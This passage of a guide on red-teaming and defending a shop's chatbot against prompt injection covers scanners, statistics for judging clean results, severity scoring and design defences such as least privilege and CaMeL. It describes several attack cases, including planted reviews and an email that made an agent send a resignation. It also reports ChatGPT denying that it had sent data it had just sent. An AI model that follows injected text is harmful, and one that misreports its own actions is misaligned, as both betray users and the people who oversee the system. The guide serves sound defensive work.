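| What may each tool do? | The model's own description, which it may have invented | The permissions granted to the tool |
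| Would anyone notice an attack? | Nothing | The logs, and whoever reads them |

If the shop rents a closed plugin, the tester may be unable to see its code. The assessment should then list the checks that could not be completed instead of treating them as passed.

Tests should run on an isolated copy of the chatbot with invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and an inbox nobody else uses. The copy needs the same system prompt, tools and permissions as the real chatbot. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, advises against testing the model alone, because risks such as excessive agency and data theft appear only when it has tools.

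With a copy, the tester can also plant a random code in another customer's order, so that a leak is unmistakable. The tester should check what the chatbot did in the record of tool calls, not rely on the chatbot's own account. Check Point's researchers saw ChatGPT deny having sent data that it had just sent.

### What a scanner does

Writing test messages by hand is slow, so testers often begin with a scanner, a program that sends prepared attacks and checks the replies. One widely used scanner is garak, a free tool from the chipmaker Nvidia. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, according to Nvidia's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Each probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, such as obeying an injected instruction, repeating training data or recommending software that doesn't exist. Garak can reword, translate or encode the prompts before sending them. By default,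 it collects five replies to each prompt, and a detector checks each one for the failure.

In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of detector. Some look for particular words, such as a phrase that a model typically prints after accepting a jailbreak. Others are small machine-learning models trained to recognise, for example, abusive language. The researchers acknowledge that a word-matching detector finds only the signs its programmer thought of.

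The result is a success rate for each attack, which garak also compares with the rates for a set of recent models. It can combine the results into an overall score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* tells users never to rely on that score in place of the full report. The score also tends to fall when garak is updated, so the shop's chatbot could appear to get worse even if the shop has changed nothing.

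Garak covers tools less thoroughly. It has a probe for chatbots that can act, but the garak documentation lists this probe as inactive by default. When a tester turns it on, a second model analyzes each tool for weaknesses and tries up to five times to exploit it, each time in a new conversation. Garak judges whether an attempt succeeded from the chatbot's replies. A chatbot that falsely claims to have paid a refund could therefore fail the test, while a real refund that the reply doesn't mention could go unnoticed. The probe also belongs to garak's third tier, and the overall score includes only the first two, so failing this probe doesn't change a chatbot's overall score.

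Giskard's *Excessive Agency (OWASP LLM 06)* describes another scanner's tests of whether a chatbot calls forbidden functions or opens other people's records. These tests are closer to what the shop needs. But a scanner connected to the chat window doesn't post a hostile review or send a calendar invitation. It also can't detect that a connector has gained a tool for deleting files or passes requests to a second AI company. The tester has to plant the outside content in the copy and read the connectors' permissions separately.

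### How often scanners misjudge replies

A scanner's success rate depends on its detectors as well as on the chatbot. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran four scanners against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. All four scanners made mistakes, and garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%. For example, one detector treated the word "unethical" as a refusal, although the model had used it while offering to write unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.

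Garak has changed a lot since then, but a newer test from the same company, Fujitsu, found the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and had different judges score the same set of roughly 23,000 replies. Garak's detectors and a general-purpose language model, Grok 4.1, disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them.

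To find out which judge was better, the researchers measured how often each agreed with a third, GPT-5.2, in those 22 categories. Garak's detectors agreed 72% of the time and Grok 89%. For attacks that try to get a model to endorse a false claim, garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time, so the scanner's result for that category was close to the reverse of the truth. Garak's detectors did better than Grok in four categories, including the one that tests whether a model will reproduce text from its training data, where they agreed with GPT-5.2 88% of the time and Grok 79%.

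These percentages measure agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. It matched a human, the study's first author, on 93% of 200 sampled replies. The 72% leaves out the three categories where the judges nearly always agreed, so it probably makes garak look somewhat worse than it is overall. The test used garak version 0.13.2. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* now explains how its developers check detectors against labelled examples, although they haven't yet checked every detector.

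Using Grok as the judge throughout added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15, which even a small company could afford. A cheaper precaution is to read the replies behind every reported success and a sample of the supposed passes.

Attack success rates from different scanners aren't comparable. By default, Strands Agents counts an attack as successful even if the chatbot only partly complied, so the same chatbot could have a much higher rate there than under a stricter rule.

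### What a clean result proves

Because a model chooses its words partly at random, an attack that fails once may work the next time. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. A true success rate is hard to reconcile with a clean result once that chance falls below 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

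$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten attempts, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. An attack that works about one time in four could therefore fail ten times in a row.

| Clean attempts | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row matches garak's default of five replies per prompt. Even the last row is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. For this reason, garak also reports how many prompts succeeded at least once. garak's *Reporting* gives the example of a jailbreak that works on 20% of replies. Somebody using it will soon get through, even though the average looks mild.

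The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, each made in a new conversation with the same version of the model. It also assumes that the detector catches every success. If the detector misses half of them, 299 apparently clean attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Garak's confidence intervals also assume a perfect detector when nobody has measured the detector's accuracy.

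Those intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results to see how much the rate varies. This is sensible when some attempts succeeded. If none did, every sample also contains no successes, so the variation is zero however few attempts there were, and the formula above is the better guide.

Test results don't show how a chatbot would respond to attacks the tester didn't try. An attacker doesn't choose at random from the tester's list, and 300 failed attempts with one wording are very little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a different wording or another language. In Serpa and colleagues' tests, dozens of models withstood every prepared attack but revealed the secret code once the agent began adapting its attacks. It is therefore better to read the source code for questions that this can settle, such as whether the order lookup checks who is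 asking.

### Rating a flaw with CVSS

Once the tester has found several flaws, the shop must decide which to fix first. Security teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a login or an action by the victim, and how much it harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services.

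CVSS can score at least some prompt injections. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, includes a GitLab record filed under prompt injection. GitLab judged that an attacker could easily exploit the flaw over the network but would need an account and some action by the victim. It rated the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high. These ratings give a CVSS version 3.1 score of 7.3, which is "high" severity.

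*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) points out that version 3.1 has no natural way to describe floods of prompts that run up a bill, agents caught in a loop of tool calls, or leaks between customers who share a model. Assessors have to approximate these with the existing categories, so quite different attacks get similar scores. Version 4.0 describes an attack's requirements and surroundings in more detail and should suit these services better.

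In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model thefts. The scores varied little, and they concluded that many of the schemes' factors are unsuitable for such attacks. For instance, a jailbreak may produce a forbidden answer without exposing data or stopping a service, so CVSS would capture little of its harm.

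Their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because three language models assigned the scores and the researchers then reviewed the models' reasoning. Similar scores could reflect either a defect in CVSS or the way those models assign scores. The researchers checked the method on nine older software flaws, and the models' CVSS ratings exactly matched the official ones in seven cases. But the official ratings had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data.

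CVSS also doesn't account for how often an attack succeeds, so an attack that works every time may get the same rating as one that works once in 50 attempts. The harm depends on what the application can do, so it makes more sense to rate the flaw in the shop's finished chatbot than to give the underlying model one score for every product that uses it.

The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the organisation that maintains the system, states that the base score measures severity. Even a well-chosen score therefore doesn't measure risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the shop stands to lose. OWASP is developing a separate severity score for AI agents, but at version 0.8 it is still a draft.

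### A score for operational risk

In *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tried to include the missing context in the score. Their method uses an extended version of garak and gives three scores from 0 to 10 for the risk to the organisation that runs the chatbot, to its users and to other people.

Each test counts for more if the failure is easy to cause. A failure that nobody provoked has a weight $\delta$ of 1.1, one that follows a plain request has 0.77, and one that takes an advanced technique such as prompt injection has 0.44. The researchers reason that a user who works hard to break a chatbot shares the blame. For each type of harm, they add up the weighted failure rates for each test and take the worst test. They then multiply by a factor for the industry or for the users' age. Leaving out the last details,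 the score for harm to others is

$$R = 10 \times \min\Big(1,\; I \times \max_{\text{tests}} \sum_t \text{hits}(t)\,\delta_t\Big),$$

where $I$ is the industry factor and the sum covers the different levels of difficulty. The age factor, which applies to misinformation, ranges from 0.5 for users aged 18 to 29 to 1.5 for children and people over 65.

The trial used a chatbot that answered questions about a university's regulations by retrieving passages from them. The researchers built it with three small models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Neural Chat, and tested each with and without what they called prompt protection, a short instruction to use the retrieved text, admit when it did not know the answer, and reply in at most three sentences.

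| Model | Instruction | Organisation | Users | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 | No | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Vicuna | No | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Neural Chat | Yes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Neural Chat | No | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues report that the protected versions were generally as safe as the other versions or safer. That is true of the risk to users, but two of the three models scored slightly worse on the risk to other people when given the instruction. This is not surprising, since the instruction doesn't forbid writing scams.

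A bigger problem is that a chatbot can score low even when it almost always complies with a harmful request. With the instruction, Neural Chat wrote the requested scam message in 99% of the tests that used a plain request and 96% of those that used an advanced technique. But its score for harm to others was 3.0, which is "low" on the CVSS scale the researchers adopted. The weighted sum is $0.99 \times 0.77 + 0.96 \times 0.44 \approx 1.18$, so a score of 3.0 implies an industry factor of about 0.25 for education. With a factor of 1, the same results would have scored the maximum of 10.

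The researchers based each industry's factor on the usual cost of its data breaches and the number of national AI policies that mention it. Education and finance received low factors, and health care received a high one. These factors may reflect how costly a breach is, but they have little to do with the harm to a scam victim, who loses the same amount whether a university's or a hospital's chatbot wrote the message.

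The method is also inconsistent. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues write that the higher of two types of harm determines the score for users, but their printed equation takes the lower. A chatbot that constantly misinforms people but never uses offensive language would score high under the first rule and close to zero under the second. Anyone adopting the score would first have to settle which rule to use.

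| | CVSS | Operational-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | One flaw | One chatbot, after a set of tests |
| Harm it considers | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Harm to the organisation, users and others |
| Difficulty of attack | Access, conditions, login, action by the victim | Unprovoked, plain request or advanced technique |
| Success rate | Not included | Included |
| Industry and users' age | Not in the base score | Always included |
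| Tools and permissions | Included through the harm they allow | Left out |

The last row matters most for the camping shop. The researchers left out excessive agency because they had a standalone chatbot in mind, so the ability to pay refunds wouldn't change the shop's score. The method is more useful for comparing two versions of the same question-answering chatbot, where the industry and age factors stay the same. For the refund tool, the shop would do better to write down the worst thing the tool could do, who could cause it and how much it would cost.

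### Reporting and retesting

The tester's report to the shop should name the boundary that failed, the consequence, the version and date, and how many of the attempts succeeded. A developer can check a finding such as "The assistant showed another customer's address in 4 of 50 attempts" again after a fix. The report should not include customers' real data.

Some flaws will be another company's responsibility. The shop is responsible for the missing check in the order lookup, but the plugin's developer is responsible for a forged system message, and the provider is partly responsible for a model that follows instructions in reviews. Vendors differ in what they accept as vulnerabilities. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded the attack between ChatGPT apps, whereas GitLab formally recorded a prompt injection in its own product. Vendors are more likely to accept a report that shows data or an action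 crossing a boundary they had promised to enforce than one that shows only that the model wrote something odd.

A formal record usually includes a CVE number, which identifies one publicly disclosed flaw. The vendor, or another organisation authorised by the CVE programme, normally issues the number after confirming the flaw. Customers who install software such as LangChain can use the number to find the update they need. A flaw that a provider repairs on its own servers may get no number, and the only trace may be a researcher's blog post. Vendors can issue numbers for hosted services too, as Microsoft has done for critical flaws in its cloud services since 2024, but this depends on each vendor's policy. A search of CVE records can therefore miss serious flaws in the services that a shop rents, so the shop should keep its own dated record of what it reported and what the vendor replied.

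After a fix, the tester repeats the attacks that succeeded, as many times as before. If an attack originally worked in 4 of 50 attempts, ten failed attempts are weak evidence that the fix works, because an unchanged chatbot would resist all ten about 43% of the time. The tester should also vary the wording, in case the fix blocks only the original message. Another round of testing is needed after any later change to the model, plugins or connector permissions, even if the operator has not changed its own code.

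## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Suppose the tester finds that a planted review can steer the camping shop's assistant. The shop can look for a model that is harder to manipulate, or limit what the assistant can do once manipulated. Training, markings around outside text, and filters make the model harder to manipulate. They usually have little effect on customers, but they only make a successful attack less likely. Permission checks and restrictions on where data may go still work when the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. They tend to affect customers more, because they also remove functions that honest customers might want.

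### Training against an automated attacker

Model developers now use AI models to write the attacks that they train against. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the method for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when they worked. The model tests each draft in a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and uses these to revise the draft several times. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeeded. In one of these, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

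OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, an AI testing company, on 1,810 selected attacks that tried to steal data, destroy it or move money. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would get through to Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time. A newer version followed in November, with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

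Anthropic's models have improved too, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and earlier figures from VentureBeat:

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
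| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

The two companies' Gray Swan results may come from different attacks and safeguards, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. Resistance also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no added safeguards.

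The Opus 4.6 figures also show that an average can mislead. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that the attack failed in some scenarios however often it was repeated and succeeded easily in others. A shop would want to know which kind of scenario its own chatbot resembles.

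Defences that do well on fixed tests often do worse against attackers who adapt. For example, OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini's preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40 after instruction-hierarchy training, and its win rate against o1 also fell. The model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed. The training seems to have made it somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, which a shop might well notice.

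### Marked text and filters

*StruQ* (2024) proposed sending instructions and outside data to the model as two separate inputs, as a parameterised query does for a database. Unlike a parameterised query, this doesn't guarantee protection, because the model still has to learn to ignore instructions in the data. Simpler markings are even less dependable. In tests of website plugins by Kaya and colleagues, tags around retrieved text made some models harder to attack and others easier.

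A filter checks text before the model reads it or before the model's answer takes effect. Many filters are language models themselves, so the attacker has to fool two models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, count filters as part of the system around the model but note that they offer no guarantee either. In their example, a filter decides whether a customer's message is on topic. If the message asks about a tent and also requests a computer program, the filter may let both through if it gives one verdict for the whole message. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that attackers can change the language, script or formatting to get past filters that look for particular words.

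Stricter filters block more honest customers. The safeguards in the Opus 4.6 test, which presumably included some filtering, lowered attackers' success rate over 200 attempts by about a quarter. That reduction is useful, but too small to justify giving the chatbot access to a bank account.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

For some website chatbots, the easiest defence is to keep the conversation history on the server, where visitors can't forge messages. The operator then has to store and protect the conversations, and loses any feature that depends on letting the browser edit them. The answers get no worse, but reviews containing malicious instructions still reach the model.

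Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current job. Progent applies this principle by checking every tool call against written rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. The rules can become stricter during a task, but loosening them requires approval. Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a simulated world in which an agent does jobs such as online banking while exposed to text planted to divert it.

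*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The agent completed 76.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 79.4% without Progent. When the agent was under attack, Progent raised its completion rate from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because the attacks diverted it less often.

The operating system can also enforce permissions. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) put an agent under the control of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that limits which functions each program may call. The agent used GPT-4o mini, and planted text often fooled it. The agent attempted 2,095 calls to functions it had no permission to use, and the kernel blocked them all. The kernel would not stop an attack that needs only permitted functions.

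*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured how many attacks get past such limits when the model does not resist. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than relying on planted text to trigger it. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, or about 3%. This is a better test of the limits than most, because a stronger model can't make them look more effective than they are.

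Requiring user confirmation lets a person stop an action before the model carries it out. OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase, and tested it on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The risk in these tasks was careless mistakes, not planted instructions. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's data leak rate barely changed, going from 4.3% to 4.5%.

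In that design the model still decides whether to ask, so an attacker who fools it may also stop it from asking. The shop would do better to have its payment service hold every refund until the customer presses a button. Either way, people have to read what they approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this burden to be light on a desktop screen and heavy on a voice assistant, and warn that tired users will approve unsafe actions. Even an attentive user can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

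Restrictions on outbound traffic can stop a manipulated model from sending data out. The shop can load images only from its own server and have its code, rather than the model, choose every web address. A general assistant loses more functionality under such restrictions. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode disables live browsing and several other features, and Check Point still found a way around it, which OpenAI has since fixed.

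### Designs that keep outside text away from decisions

Giving each third-party app its own context is one way to separate text from power, at the price of lost details and extra computing time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply the idea more generally. Once the assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The shop could use each of the designs for a different job:

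| Design | In the camping shop | What the shop gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send a link to the last order", and never sees the result | Requests that nobody foresaw | The model picks the wrong item |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads the courier's note | Changing course because of what the note contains | The note alters the wording of the answer |
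| Map and reduce | A separate model reads each review and reports only whether it mentions a leak | Details that don't fit a yes or no | A false review counts as one complaint |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the reviews, and the model with tools handles the summary without seeing it | Decisions that depend on the summary | The summary misleads the customer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program for the whole task before any outside text arrives | Tasks that are hard to plan in advance | Outside text changes a value in the program |
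| Context minimisation | The application deletes the customer's message before the model words the search results | Answers that refer back to the message | The message influences the search itself |

In the dual LLM design, ordinary code connects the two models. The model with tools might output a command to send "the summary in box 3" to the customer, and the code inserts the text only when it sends the message. An instruction in the summary therefore never reaches the model that could act on it.

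CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this separation with a program written in advance. It also tracks where every value came from. As *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) explains, CaMeL attaches labels to the values and checks them against a policy at each tool call. In simplified form, let $S(v)$ be the set of sources that contributed to a value $v$. If the program computes $v$ from $a$ and $b$, then

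$$S(v) = S(a) \cup S(b).$$

The shop could require that a refund's account number satisfy $S(v) \subseteq T$, where $T$ contains only the shop's payment records. A number that came wholly or partly from a review would fail the test, however convincing the review.

A defence that blocks attacks can also prevent a system from completing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared three systems on AgentDojo, using adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, though the adaptation may have put it at a disadvantage. Progent and SecureClaw, the researchers' own system, each completed 59. At least 20 attacks (3.2%) succeeded against Progent, a higher rate than in its own evaluation.

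Several successors try to keep the tracking while losing less usefulness, or to check more. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs and can check that steps come in the right order. The shop could use it to ensure that every refund is approved first. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists others, including Fides, which labels data by both secrecy and trustworthiness, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the inputs to a sensitive tool.

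*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call immediately before it runs. It first freezes the call's inputs so that nothing can change them after the check. It looks up where each value came from and works out what the call would do, such as whose record it would change. Then it compares those effects with what the logged-in user's own request authorises, and text written by the model can't extend that authority.

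On eight tests with three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate outright in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Agents lost at most three percentage points of usefulness. Li and colleagues removed its parts in turn and found that most of the security came from checking effects against the user's authority, which is closer to least privilege than to tracing data. They also let an attacker adapt to the defence, and it failed on all 30 targets. By the formula for clean test results, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

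A tool that somebody has already reviewed may still need a check at every call. Li and colleagues show why with two versions of an email tool that have identical code but different descriptions. One description tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other tells it to copy a password from the context. They prove that if a reviewer's method gives both versions the same verdict, the reviewer cannot safely drop the later check for either. Connectors that rewrite their tool descriptions after approval are another reason to check each call.

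### The shop assistant with both kinds of defence

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions and handles returns like the camping shop's. They assume its document store contains no product reviews, so they worry mainly about the customer's own messages. The camping shop does use reviews, so it has to plan for hostile ones.

Suppose it chooses a well-trained model, ties the order lookup to the login session, and pays refunds only to the original card after the customer presses a button:

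| What somebody tries | The model | The limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer argues for a half-price tent | Usually refuses | The checkout rejects the discount | A written promise that the shop has to disown |
| A customer asks for somebody else's order | Usually refuses | The lookup finds no match | A thief with the other customer's login can still see the order |
| A review asks for a refund | Usually ignores it | The payment service waits for the button | A customer who presses it without reading |
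| A review asks the assistant to praise a groundsheet | Usually ignores it | None, because recommending products is the assistant's job | Slanted advice |
| A review falsely claims that the tent leaks | Has no instruction to ignore | None | A wrong answer |

The limits protect orders and money well, but they do almost nothing to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Accuracy still depends on the model and on what the shop lets it read. Instead of leaving out the reviews, the shop could use the map-and-reduce design and report, for example, that 3 of 40 reviewers mentioned a leak. One false review would then change the count by one, although someone who posts ten can still distort it.

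### Whether prompt injection can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It considers firm guarantees difficult because a browser agent can encounter hostile text in any email, document or web page, and can do most of what its user can do. OpenAI aims instead to find attacks before criminals do and to make them steadily harder to carry out. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks, which is a manual form of least privilege.

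The results for Opus 5 led The Decoder to suggest seven months later that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but it is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, and it is weaker evidence about other kinds of scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

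Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for guarantees by design, and they are no more optimistic about the models than OpenAI is. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. As evidence, they cite image recognition, where researchers have failed for over a decade to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling the software. But they claim that a *restricted* agent can provably resist prompt injection, because the guarantee comes from ordinary code. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what to build. OpenAI wants to keep an agent that can do nearly anything and accepts some remaining risk. The design approach gives up part of that generality, which is easy for a shop's chatbot and much harder for an agent that browses the web.

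A flow-tracking guarantee covers only the flows that the system tracks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL misses some. For example, a program might set a flag to "no" and change it to "yes" if a private note mentions an illness. The flag gets the note's label only if the program makes that change. Otherwise it stays an unlabelled "no", and the policy would let it out even though it reveals that the note doesn't mention an illness.

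Designers also loosen their own rules to keep a system usable, and reviewers then have to judge whether each exception is safe. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but all the published test results, including the loss of at most three points, come from a looser version that can restore a blocked call or repair it without a second check. Even the strict version's guarantee covers only the data paths that PACE has on record, and its search for copied secrets can miss text that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up.
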